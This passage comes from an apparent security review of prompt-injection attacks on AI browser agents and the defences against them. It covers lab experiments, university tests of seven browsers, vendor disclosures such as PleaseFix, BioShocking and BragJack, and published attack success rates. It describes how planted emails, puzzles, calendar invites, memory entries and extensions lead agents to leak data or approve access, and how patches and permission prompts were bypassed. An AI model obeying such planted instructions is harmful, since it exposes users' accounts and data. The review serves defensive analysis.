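| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% | 88.9% | 82.2% |

The zeros follow largely from the design, because a fooled model can't complete any of these attacks without approval if the labels are right and the harness works as intended. The experiment confirms that the software worked as intended with five models, but it doesn't test whether website operators will label their pages correctly, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

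The task completion figures are more informative, because the rules didn't guarantee them. Compared with no defence, SPIDES lowered the agent's completion rate by 11 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Terra but raised it with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped some undefended runs when the model read login details or phishing messages, and hiding that material prevented some of these refusals. Such refusals may also explain why fewer attacks succeeded against the undefended Opus models.

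Hiding instructions was not enough without the later checks. An earlier design, UCM, also hides untrusted text but lets the second model pass short answers, such as a number or a choice from a list, back to the main model. UCM stopped all the attacks that used instructions, but attacks that used false information, such as a false phone number, succeeded in 43% to 63% of attempts. SPIDES stopped these attacks by asking for approval after the main model had seen the information.

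The simulated user in these tests never made a mistake. It approved everything on harmless tasks and, during attacks, refused any request the attacker had influenced. But a real office worker might well approve the false phone number.

The number of approval requests matters for the same reason. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and SOPGuard asked for 0.22. Only 15 of the 56 tasks required the agent to choose actions based on what it had read, so an errand like the office worker's could need many more approvals. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of model use, from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42.

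### Why SOPGuard's results differ

SOPGuard had a violation rate of zero on SOPBench, but 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks got past it on MicroNet. The benchmarks measure different harms. SOPBench counts private data written from one site into another without the user's authorisation, which is what SOPGuard checks for. On MicroNet, half the attacks aim to cause an unauthorised action, such as a purchase, which may not involve moving text between sites. In 26 of the 56 attacks, the harm happens on the same site that carried the attack.

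In the social network example, a direct message gets the agent to publish the user's recovery email address. SOPGuard never requested approval and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs, whereas SPIDES stopped it every time.

The model could also resist the attacker in SOPBench, whereas MicroNet usually assumed that it obeyed. The MicroNet figures are therefore more useful for judging what would remain protected if the model failed completely than for estimating how often an attacker would succeed against a real model. Because the simulated user refused anything the attacker had influenced, nearly all of SOPGuard's failures on MicroNet must be cases in which it didn't ask the user.

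MicroNet also shows that SOPGuard asks for unnecessary approvals. In a harmless task, checking a deal website's discount against the normal price, it asked for 33 approvals over 25 runs. SPIDES asked for none in 21 runs and nine across the other four. The researchers also added approval requests to SOPGuard until it gave the same protection as SPIDES. In that comparison, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard with every model, as long as the user would answer no more than eight requests.

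Each defence did best on a benchmark built by its own developers. Testing SPIDES on SOPBench would be useful because SOPBench's pages have no labels, so an instruction planted in a comment on a trusted site could reach the model as trusted content. SOPGuard would still have the origins it needs on those pages. A company that can't get labels from the websites its agents use should therefore give little weight to SPIDES's zeros.

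### Checking approvals at the service

The third experiment, published by Hossen in October 2026, puts the check in the service that receives the agent's request, where the agent's borrowed authority takes effect. The agents used Browser Use, an open-source harness, with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, and all the websites ran on a test server. The attacker could write text on one page that the agent would read, but couldn't change the service, the model or the user's request.

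Both scenarios were described earlier. In one, the user asks only for a summary, but the agent approves a consent screen. In the other, the agent is doing setup work, and a page supplies the address for the account's billing events. The malicious note was only two sentences long in each. An attack counted as successful if the service recorded an approval or address that the user's request had not named.

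Without a defence, all 73 attacks succeeded, 53 of them on the consent screen and 20 with the billing address. Hossen then tried a written policy telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's request could authorise access. Seven of ten attacks on the consent screen still succeeded.

The same policy looked much stronger on another version of the pages, where only one attack in ten succeeded. Those pages marked the malicious note as untrusted in their code and used standard terms for granting access. With only ten runs per version, the attack's true success rate on the first version could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. But the comparison suggests that researchers can overrate a defence by testing it on pages that give the model helpful clues, such as labels that real attackers have no reason to add.

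In Hossen's own defence, the authority envelope gate, the service receives the list of approvals before the agent starts. The list names the application and account for consent requests, and the web address for billing events. The service rejects any request that doesn't match the list, which a malicious page can't change even if it changes the agent's request.

Rejecting every request would also stop every attack, so the control runs matter as much as the attacks:

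| Runs | What the user's task authorised | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No approval or address | None | 73 of 73 completed |
| Attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 | No approval | Written policy | 7 of 10 completed |
| Attack | No approval or address | Check at the service | 0 of 70 completed |
| Harmless page | No approval or address | Mostly with the check | 0 of 92 sent a request |
| Authorised action | The action the page led to | Check at the service | 73 of 73 completed |
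| Near miss | Access to a different account | Check at the service | 0 of 13 completed |

The harmless pages show that the agents didn't approve things at random. In the near-miss runs, the user authorised access to one account, but the consent screen was for another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five of its runs, and the service rejected each attempt. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and never pressed the button. A list that named only the application, and not the account, would have let Haiku's approvals through.

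The check did not make the agents harder to deceive. In all 70 attacks against it, the agent still sent the malicious request, and some agents tried more than once, for a total of 103 rejected requests. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent's final message recommended that the user approve the access request, which would give the attacker the same access. Hossen therefore recommends that the service send its decision directly to the user, not only through the agent's summary.

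The attack succeeded in every undefended run with a clear, visible note and the two models that Hossen tested most. On the version of the pages with the helpful clues, the older GPT-5.4 completed the approval in only four of ten runs. When Hossen worded the note less directly and put it in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the approval in four of ten runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

The result of zero with the defence depends on the list being correct. In some runs Hossen wrote the list by hand, and in others a simple program extracted it from requests with a fixed wording. Software that had to interpret ordinary requests would make mistakes, blocking actions the user wanted or allowing ones they didn't. The service also has to know that an agent is using the session and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't interfere with. Both are easier to arrange when the company runs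 the service itself.

The design suits some of the office worker's actions much better than others. Updating contact details never requires giving an outside application access to the company's mail, so the list of approved applications would be empty and the service could reject all such requests without interfering with the task. The design suits changes to phone numbers badly, because Hossen's rule gives an empty list to any task whose details come from a page. A database that applied it to customer records would reject the correct updates along with the false one.

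The test service also had no login step and never asked the user to confirm their identity before granting access. Many real services similarly reuse an open session. Others ask for a password or fingerprint before a sensitive approval, or require an administrator to grant it, and an agent that could not provide the credentials or obtain the administrator's approval could not finish the attack alone. Hossen's 73 successes therefore apply to services where a signed-in browser is enough to grant access.

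## Outside tests of released browser agents

Most of the laboratory experiments used open-source harnesses and websites that the researchers had built. University researchers and security companies have also attacked released products, usually without seeing the vendor's code. A successful attack on one of these products proves that an attacker can use something they write, such as an email, to reach something the user wants to protect. It rarely shows how often the attack works, because most testers publish a working example without counting failed attempts. Vendors also change these products so often that an attack from February may no longer work in December.

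### Seven browsers tested by hand

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, examined the same questions in seven products in late January and early February 2026 and presented the results that April. They assumed that some prompt injections would succeed and wanted to know what the browser would still protect. The products were Brave's Leo assistant, Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Copilot in Microsoft Edge, Firefox's AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They tested Atlas with and without its Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT operates web pages itself.

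The researchers built test pages about a fictional person called Alice, with a different animal in each place an agent might look. On one page Alice liked cats, and in an iframe from another site she liked horses. They then asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the iframe. Other animals appeared in a second tab, in hidden parts of the page's code, below the visible part of the page, or only for a visitor with a particular cookie. They also tested whether the agent could read what the user had typed, fill in a text field, run its own code in a page and remember earlier conversations.

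| Product | Read iframes from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Typed text when the user asked | Used earlier conversations in other tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |
| Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Only through memory | Asked to switch to Agent Mode | Yes |
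| Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" means the agent took the action being tested at least once, and a "no" means it failed or refused in at least three attempts, each in a new conversation. Three attempts is a small number, since an agent that complied half the time would still refuse all three times in one test out of eight.

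A "no" can also mean either that the browser's software makes the action impossible or that the model declined to do it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner usually couldn't tell which, and the difference matters because an attacker may be able to persuade a model to do something it first refused. Firefox's limits are clearly in the software. When the user presses a button, the browser sends the model the main text of the page, and the user can see exactly what it sent. The cause was less clear for Atlas outside Agent Mode. Its assistant sometimes included text from iframes in its summaries in early trials but consistently left it out later, so the restriction may have come from the model.

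Every product's assistant could read the page as the signed-in user saw it, although Atlas's Agent Mode first had to be switched to its logged-in setting.

### Preconditions and a completed attack

Four products could both read iframes from other sites and type into pages: Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet. Together, these abilities allow data theft that the same-origin policy normally prevents. The theft can occur when a user asks for a summary of a page that embeds content from another site. If one of the two sites is malicious and the agent obeys its instructions, the agent includes the other site's private text in the summary and types it into a form that sends it to the attacker.

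Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed this theft only on Atlas. In one test, the outer page stole text from the iframe, and in the other, the iframe stole text from the outer page. The second is the more realistic threat because ordinary sites often embed advertisements. If the office worker's webmail showed advertisements, a malicious one could obtain the text of whatever email was open. In the first, an attacker who embeds a bank's page will usually get nothing useful, because many sites refuse to appear inside other pages and browsers often withhold cookies from those that do.

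Even the Atlas attack used a simplified prompt injection. In a separate test, the researchers told each agent to follow any instructions on the page. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Gemini, Claude and Comet refused. The Atlas result shows that the browser did nothing to stop data crossing between sites once the agent followed the page's instructions, but it is weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could take over an ordinary request.

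The other three products met the attack's preconditions, but the researchers found no injection that worked against them. The researchers did not try hard to find one, because they were studying the browser around the model. Their record of each product's access at the time is fairly reliable. The refusals are less reassuring, because a better-written instruction might have succeeded.

The same access could let one site cause actions on another. Claude in Chrome was the only product that would run its own code in a page, and the researchers used this to make instructions in an iframe change the surrounding page. Claude asked for confirmation first, even though they had turned on the setting that lets it act without asking. A user who agreed would have completed the attack. Claude and Atlas's Agent Mode could also read a password that the browser displayed as dots, so the model may see any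 password a user types into a page during a task.

### What restrictive designs give up

Brave, Edge and Firefox avoided these attacks largely because their assistants could do little. The office worker could ask any of them to summarise a customer's email but would then have to type the new phone number into the database by hand. The assistant therefore couldn't change the wrong record, though a misleading summary could still lead the worker to do so.

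Edge's results were mixed. Its assistant seemed unable to detect iframes, but it was the only one that read tabs from different sites without asking permission. With the inbox and the customer database open, the malicious email and the customer records could both reach the model in the same conversation. At the time, the assistant could not type the records into a page, so an attacker would have had difficulty getting them out.

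That protection may not have lasted. In August 2026, Bargury's company, Zenity, reported attacks in which Edge's agent leaked the user's browsing history and damaged a database. Presumably Microsoft had given the agent new abilities, or Zenity tested a mode that the university had not. During the university's experiments, Google added a feature to Chrome called Auto Browse, which let Gemini type into pages. A security team that chooses a product because it can't act has to check after each update that it still can't.

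In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise people to avoid agentic browsers for now. On the study's website, they recommend caution and single out Claude in Chrome as especially powerful because it can run code in pages. They consider Brave, Edge and Firefox safer but more limited. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, which is relevant to Edge's safer rating, though the paper also reports that Edge has unusually free access to tabs.

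The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. According to the paper, Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, and OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not replied when the paper came out. The website, however, lists Firefox both as declining and as not replying, probably by mistake. A University of Washington news page lists Perplexity as declining, perhaps because it answered after the paper was finished. All three accounts agree that OpenAI declined and Anthropic didn't reply.

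### Brave and Comet

Security companies usually look for a single damaging attack and publish it with a name. Brave set the pattern in August 2025 with an attack on Comet. The attacker hid an instruction in a Reddit comment. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent opened the user's email and sent messages to an outside server, according to SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack*.

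Brave makes a competing browser, so it had an interest in showing that Comet was unsafe, but its researchers later tested other browsers too. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib concluded that the problem was systemic and not limited to one company. Sahib writes on his website, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, that the work influenced later products and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. The original attack is now mainly of historical interest because Comet has changed a great deal, but later attacks have the same structure.

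### PleaseFix

In March 2026, Zenity (2026) announced a family of attacks called PleaseFix. The name refers to ClickFix, a trick that uses a fake error message to persuade a person to run a harmful command. PleaseFix attacks trick the agent instead of a person.

The first two attacks were on Comet, and both could begin with a calendar invitation that the user asked the agent to accept. In one, the agent read files on the user's computer and sent them to the attacker, while giving the user the response they expected. In the other, it used 1Password, a password manager the user had unlocked, to steal logins or take over the account. Zenity calls attacks like these "zero-click" because the user never clicks on anything malicious, but the user must still give the agent a task that leads it to the attacker's text.

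Perplexity fixed the file-access flaw before Zenity's announcement, though its first attempt failed. VPN Central's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* reports that Zenity disclosed the problem in October 2025 and got around the first fix in late January. Perplexity issued another patch on February 11, and Zenity confirmed two days later that the original attack no longer worked. Zenity's summary describes two ways around Perplexity's block. An attacker's prompts can't override a software rule like this one, as they might override a model's instructions, but the rule covered only some of the ways to request a local file. 1Password attributed the theft of logins to Comet's design, not to a flaw in its own product.

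Zenity presented a larger set of attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* lists their results:

| Products | What carried the attack or what it reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email in an inbox the user wanted summarised | The attacker got Gmail data and the user's Google Drive, and took over Slack, X and Claude accounts |
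| Comet | A calendar invitation | The attacker got local files and control of the password manager |
| Atlas | A link under a social media post | The agent sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp, and in a second attack ordered Amazon goods for the attacker |
| Comet, Gemini in Chrome, Edge | Services running on the user's own computer | The attacker gained control of the machine through Comet or Gemini, and damaged a database through Edge |
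| Gemini in Chrome, Edge, Atlas | False entries in the browser's history | Gemini deleted online servers, Edge leaked the user's browsing history, and Atlas gave the attacker access to private code |

The Claude attack is the closest to the office worker's situation, and it weakens one of the simplest precautions, signing out of the payments site. Signing out keeps the agent from using that session, but the attacker took over the victim's other accounts through password resets, and many services send reset messages by email. An agent that can read the inbox may therefore be able to get back into an account the worker has signed out of. The worker's company would need to find out which accounts can be recovered through that inbox, as well as which sites are open in the browser.

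Zenity reports that the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting, so a team that relies on this mode should find out which actions Claude asks about.

The Amazon attack also passed from one company's agent to another's, which the earlier threat models hardly discuss. Atlas filled the shopping cart and changed the delivery address, but couldn't check out. The attacker got around OpenAI's controls on Atlas by having it ask Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order. A team that lists what its agent can do should include any other agents it can ask for help.

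A browser with no cookies may still reach printers and routers, and the attacks on local services show that the same concern applies to the user's own machine. Programmers often run database consoles and similar tools locally, and these tend to trust anything on the same computer. Comet opened local pages freely. Gemini and Edge tried to block them, but Zenity got past both blocks.

SecurityWeek reports that Zenity attributes the Atlas attacks to the product's design rather than to ordinary software bugs. Bargury took the same view of PleaseFix, telling CTech, an Israeli technology news site, that it was "not a bug we can patch away".

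According to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, some of the five companies issued fixes and others argued that the products were working as intended. CTech doesn't say which company gave which response, so only the Comet fix is well documented. Vendors that call a behaviour intended don't deny that it happens but dispute who should prevent the harm, and customers may have to prevent it themselves if vendors won't.

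Zenity also has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells software that monitors and restricts AI agents, and it announced $125 million in new funding the week of the Black Hat presentation. It therefore had a reason to choose the most alarming examples and to describe the problem as one browser vendors can't solve alone. Perplexity's fixes are good evidence that the Comet attack was real, but they don't show much about how often it would have worked, and Zenity's summary gives no success rates.

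### BioShocking

In June 2026, LayerX, a browser-security company, published an attack on six products: Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. It named the attack BioShocking after a video game whose main character accepts a false reality. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a malicious page, and the puzzle rewards deliberately wrong answers. Once the agent acts as if the usual rules don't apply, the puzzle leads it to copy login credentials from the user's private code repository and give them to the attacker.

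All six agents did this. LayerX had put the credentials in a harmless text file for the test, so it stole nothing of value, but the agents had no information showing that the file was harmless. LayerX doesn't report how many attempts each agent needed or how often any of them refused.

The attack depends on a less ordinary request than PleaseFix does, since few office workers would ask an agent to play a game on an unfamiliar site while signed in to company accounts. But it supports the criticism that threat models focus too much on hidden commands. The puzzle was in plain view, and much of the attack consisted of changing how the agent interpreted its situation, so a filter that looked only for concealed instructions might have missed it.

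LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before reading anything from a signed-in account. Most confirmation prompts appear before an agent changes or sends something. In this attack, such a prompt would have appeared after the agent had read the credentials. But asking before every read could require the office worker to approve each email the agent opened, unless one approval covered the whole inbox.

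Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, gives only LayerX's account of how the vendors responded. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't respond. Anthropic tried to fix the problem, but LayerX found that the patch failed. LayerX sent its first reports in October 2025 and its last, to Anthropic, in January 2026, so the account is somewhat old, and the finding about the failed patch may not apply to the current extension.

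Like Zenity, LayerX sells protection against the problems it finds. The site that carries its *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (2026) also advertises its security platform for AI and browsers. Akamai, a larger security company, has acquired LayerX. A security team can reasonably use such disclosures as a list of attacks to try on its own set-up. The number of published attacks is a poor basis for ranking products, since testers tend to choose well-known products and vendors differ in how readily they discuss fixes.

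### Attacks that stay in memory

An agent may remember what was on a malicious page after the user closes it. Near the end of the University of Washington experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet what animals Alice liked. Comet listed seven, collected from pages on different sites over many conversations. Atlas and Gemini also combined information from earlier conversations.

In that test, the combined answer was correct. But if one of the pages had belonged to an attacker and named a false animal, the agent might have added it to the list. The attacker wouldn't need a prompt injection, because the agent would only be remembering what it had read. Trail of Bits also found that an attacker could plant false information in a conversation's history without the user noticing.

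Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing site that imitates a bank and displays a false phone number. The agent might recognise the site as fake while visiting it. Weeks later, when the user asks for the bank's number, the agent may remember the number but not that the site was fake. The two researchers had already seen Atlas lose track of which tab a fact came from. Roesner told the university's news service that agents probably mix information from different origins because they revise and compress their memories.

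The same could happen with instructions. In a hypothetical example from the University of Washington, a Reddit page contains an instruction for the agent to post the user's bank number on its next visit. The agent may refuse at the time but store the text, and later treat it as something it knows about the user. Comet's list of animals shows that a released product had the kind of memory this would require.

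In Zenity's attack on browser history, a single click by the user or the agent let an attacker add false entries, which the agent later treated as facts about the user. The results in Zenity's demonstrations included the deletion of the user's servers. The entries remain until the user clears the history. Starting a new conversation or clearing the agent's own memory doesn't remove them, because the browser stores them separately.

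Several frameworks need adjusting to handle this. Under Meta's Rule of Two, browser history leaves the same gap between sessions as an agent's own notes. Under Trail of Bits' proposed policy, the harness would have to add the origins of anything the agent remembers from earlier chats to the new chat's list of origins. Otherwise, text from a malicious site could influence the agent while that list was still empty. Information-flow control handles this more naturally by storing a label with each memory, but this works only if the label survives when the model rewrites several memories as one.

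Memory also changes which products seem safest. Roesner and Kohlbrenner considered Claude in Chrome especially risky because of its access to pages, but in their tests it didn't save conversations to the user's account or use earlier ones. On memory, it did better than Atlas, Gemini and Comet. A company worried about an attacker changing records today might rank these products differently from one worried about a stored instruction that takes effect next month.

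### Malicious extensions

Browser extensions are small programs that users install for tasks such as blocking advertisements or checking spelling. They run in the same browser as the agent, and a malicious one can send it instructions without putting any text on an attacker's website. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, warns more generally that a privileged assistant in the browser may let attackers issue commands to the browser.

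In September 2026, the security company Forever Security described BragJack, an attack on five products: Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In each, the model runs on the vendor's servers, and software in the browser carries out its commands. That software accepts commands only from the vendor's own web page. Browser extensions can have permission to change web pages, and Forever Security's extension used this permission to take over the vendor's page and send commands as though they came from the vendor.

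The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that an extension could control the agent in every product tested except Chrome. In Chrome, the extension could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone. Comet was the worst case because the extension could both control the agent and read files and browsing history.

The attacker must first get the user to install the extension. The Hacker News describes the findings as demonstrations, not attacks seen in real use. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed Edge's in July. Both flaws are listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but the findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude are not and rest on Forever Security's own account. The company reports receiving a bounty for each of the five findings, from $600 for Claude to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet.

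An extension that can change web pages is dangerous even without an agent, since it could alter the office worker's webmail directly. The agent matters most when it lets an extension do something it has no permission to do, such as reading files on the computer. In spring 2026, LayerX showed that even an extension with no permissions could direct Claude in Chrome to share a private file from Google Drive, summarise Gmail messages and delete the evidence. This is close to Hardy's compiler, since a program with no right to the file got it through another program that had that right.

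Anthropic released a patch on May 6 that added permission prompts for sensitive actions. According to *open sesame*, a newsletter by aicentral, LayerX bypassed the patch within three hours and again got the agent to act without the user's consent. CyberScoop quotes Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, as calling the attack a useful demonstration that monitoring an agent's prompts is "fundamentally insufficient". The clicks and file transfers come from a product the user installed on purpose, so the company's other security software may not flag them as malicious either.

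Frameworks that track data between websites mostly leave out malicious browser extensions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attacker is a website or an embedded page. Shapira and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the agent or hijack the browser session. SOPGuard and SPIDES track where page content came from, but an extension that poses as the vendor or the user gives orders that the harness already trusts. The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two have a similar gap, because under both, the risk depends on whether the agent reads untrusted content. A team that restricts its agent to the company's own websites might conclude that no attacker can reach it, even though an extension could still give it orders.

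The older, broader lists cover this kind of attack better. An extension that issues orders while posing as the vendor counts as spoofing in STRIDE, and OWASP's supply chain entry could cover an add-on that arrives with the browser's other software. A team couldn't use either list to find out which extensions can reach its agent, but either might prompt someone to check.

Approval prompts also need protection from extensions. In November 2026, researchers showed that an extension could abuse Claude Dispatch, a feature connected to Anthropic's desktop app, to approve prompts and run code on the user's computer, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). A prompt inside a web page is a poor safeguard if an extension can approve it. Irshad and colleagues propose showing the confirmation in the browser's own interface, which ordinary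 extensions have much less power to change. A fresh browser profile, which OpenAI recommends to developers, would normally keep the user's extensions and cookies away from the agent.

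## What developers build and measure themselves

Developers can run tests that outsiders usually can't, such as switching off one safeguard at a time and repeating an attack hundreds of times, but they also decide which results to release. Their design posts and system cards (the reports that accompany new models) also serve as threat models. In each, the developer assumes a particular attacker, trusts certain parts of the product and leaves some decisions to the user.

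### Chrome's layered design

Google has published an unusually detailed design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, assumes that an attacker can put text on a malicious site, in an iframe on an ordinary site, or in something like a customer review to get the agent to make a payment or leak data. Parker accepts that such text may mislead the model that plans the agent's actions, so the design trusts the browser's own code and some additional models that don't read raw web pages. The threats Parker describes don't include a malicious extension, which is the attacker in BragJack.

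If the office worker gives Chrome's agent the usual errand, the planning model reads the attacker's email when the agent opens it. Google has trained the model on known attacks and uses spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the model to prefer the user's and developer's instructions. Meanwhile, a classifier scans the page for prompt injection, and Chrome won't act on content that the classifier flags. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch everything.

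After the planning model proposes an action, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can only approve or reject it. The critic receives a description of the action but no raw page content, so text in the attacker's email can't reach it directly. After a rejection, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

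The critic would probably reject a payment, because the worker asked only for updated customer records. It would probably approve the false phone number, because the worker asked for this kind of update and the critic can't see the email to compare its sender with the record. Keeping page content from the critic makes the critic harder to manipulate but also hides the evidence of this attack. An attacker may still have some indirect influence if the description includes the text that the agent intends to type, because part of that text may have come from the email.

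Agent Origin Sets limit which websites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function sorts the relevant sites into read-only origins, where the agent can only read pages, and read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. Chrome withholds iframes from any other origin, so an unrelated advertisement embedded in the page never reaches the model. A version of the critic checks that a new site is relevant before the planning model can visit it, and makes the same check when a page sends the browser to a new site by itself.

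For this errand, the payments site should be in neither set, even though the browser is signed in to it. The webmail and the customer database would both have to be read-writable, because the agent has to click on messages to open them. Like Trail of Bits' policy, the sets would therefore block an instruction to move money but not one to forward the company's mail. They work better for a task such as reading reviews on one site and buying from another, because the review site can be read-only.

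Chrome also limits the model to writing web addresses that are known and public, to stop data from leaving inside an address. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Chrome also asks the user before certain steps, and it enforces some of these requests more strictly than others. It asks before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites. The agent also needs permission to sign in with a saved password, which the model can't read. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, including forwarding the company's mail, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" for permission or have the user complete the step.

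Unlike the full design, the first release tracked only the read-writable set, so Chrome had no category for sites that the agent could read but not act on. A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome could read an iframe from another site. This suggests that Chrome wasn't yet hiding all such content, although their question may have made the iframe seem relevant to the task.

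In June, Google (2026) published advice for developers whose agents use WebMCP, which lets websites offer functions directly to an agent in the browser. In it, Google recommends limiting an agent to origins relevant to its task but doesn't say whether Chrome has added the read-only set. A team that wants to rely on that set should test whether Chrome has it.

Google's advice also covers attacks that Parker's design post doesn't discuss. A malicious site can hide instructions in the names or descriptions of its functions, and an honest site can return a stranger's comment that contains instructions. Google recommends rejecting very long replies, because more untrusted text gives an attacker more room, and assuming that every function changes something unless its description or annotations clearly indicate otherwise. But the website writes those descriptions and annotations, so a malicious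 site could label a harmful function as read-only, and an agent that relied on the label could run it without confirmation.

### What other developers rely on

OpenAI has put more emphasis on training the model to resist attacks. In a post about Atlas, it described an attacker who targets the agent inside the browser instead of deceiving the user or exploiting a software flaw. The company hoped people would eventually trust the agent as they would a security-conscious colleague. ITPro reports that OpenAI gave Atlas a model trained against attacks and set up a "rapid response loop" to find and address new ones. In December 2025, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

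OpenAI still relies heavily on training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI also monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools. The model receives written instructions, called a "confirmation policy", on when to ask the user. The policy works only if the model recognises that a step falls under it and stops. Chrome's list of sensitive sites, by contrast, still works after an attacker has fooled the planning model.

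OpenAI leaves some important limits to the customer. The Collab365 blog post *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that enterprise access to the model was off by default at launch. It also describes controls that can restrict websites, desktop applications, uploads, downloads and browsing history, and set when a person must confirm an action. The office worker's company could approve the webmail and the database but not the payments site. For this errand, that would have much the same effect as Chrome's origin sets, but an administrator would have to anticipate what the errand needs. If another task required the payments site, the administrator might approve it for every task.

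In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic assumes an attacker who plants instructions in content such as an email and doesn't need to target a particular person. It warns that any agent that can read private data and act for the user is exposed. Anthropic adds two checks around the model and calls the combination "auto mode". Prompt injection probes inspect incoming content before the model acts on it, and a classifier can block dangerous actions before the harness carries them out. The classifier does some of the reviewing that Chrome leaves to the user, so the user makes fewer decisions, but security depends more on another model.

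Microsoft and Perplexity offer less to compare. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's defences as strengthened standing instructions, spotlighting, the detection product Prompt Shields, and FIDES, the information-flow design discussed earlier. Microsoft developed FIDES, but Edge's agent may not use it. Perplexity's block on local files is a software rule like Chrome's restriction on web addresses, but it protects only the user's files. Zenity bypassed the block before Perplexity patched it.

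### Published attack rates

The September 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI report attack success rates for several kinds of test. Some of these tests use a benchmark from Gray Swan, which tests AI security. The benchmark contains about 1,800 attacks that people wrote for public competitions. Gray Swan selected them because they worked on many models. The attacks are fixed rather than adapted to the model under test.

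| Model and test | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards against injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser | Fixed attacks, first developed against an older Claude model | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Off | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser | The same | The same | Auto mode on | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, desktop | A program optimised on the test scenarios | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Off | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
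| Claude Fable 5.1, desktop | The same | The same | Probes on | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan desktop scenarios | Fixed attacks | Up to 15 | Off | 4.1% chance of at least one success |
| Claude Fable 5.1, all Gray Swan scenarios | Fixed attacks | Up to 15 | Off | 1.0% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-6 Astra, all Gray Swan scenarios | Fixed attacks | Up to 15 | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
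| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |

Anthropic's browser test is the closest to a signed-in session. It ran in the software behind Claude Cowork, and each scenario included a program that checked whether the attack had worked. With auto mode on, all 1,100 attack attempts failed. That is a strong result against those attacks, but Anthropic had developed them against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on the newer models. An attacker who could study auto mode and revise the attacks might do better.

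The card's coding tests show how much a better attacker can raise the success rate. Gray Swan's attack program succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts with the probes off. A version trained for longer and on more varied attacks succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Turning the probes on reduced this to 18.21%. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as highly permissive because it had practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, advantages that real attackers usually lack. These were not browser tasks, but the results are a good reason not to treat the low rates in the table as fixed properties of the model.

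Another safeguard switches requests that seem to involve hacking or dangerous biology from Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model. Of the 29 browser attacks that succeeded with the injection safeguards off, 20 were against Claude Opus 4.8, the older model used for hacking-related requests, although only 11% of attempts reached it. That works out to a success rate of about one in six for attempts that went to Opus 4.8 and less than 1% for those that Fable 5.1 handled alone. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of attack that trigger the switch, and Anthropic found that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios. Still, a customer who selects one model may be relying on another's resistance to attack, and an attacker might try to trigger the switch on purpose.

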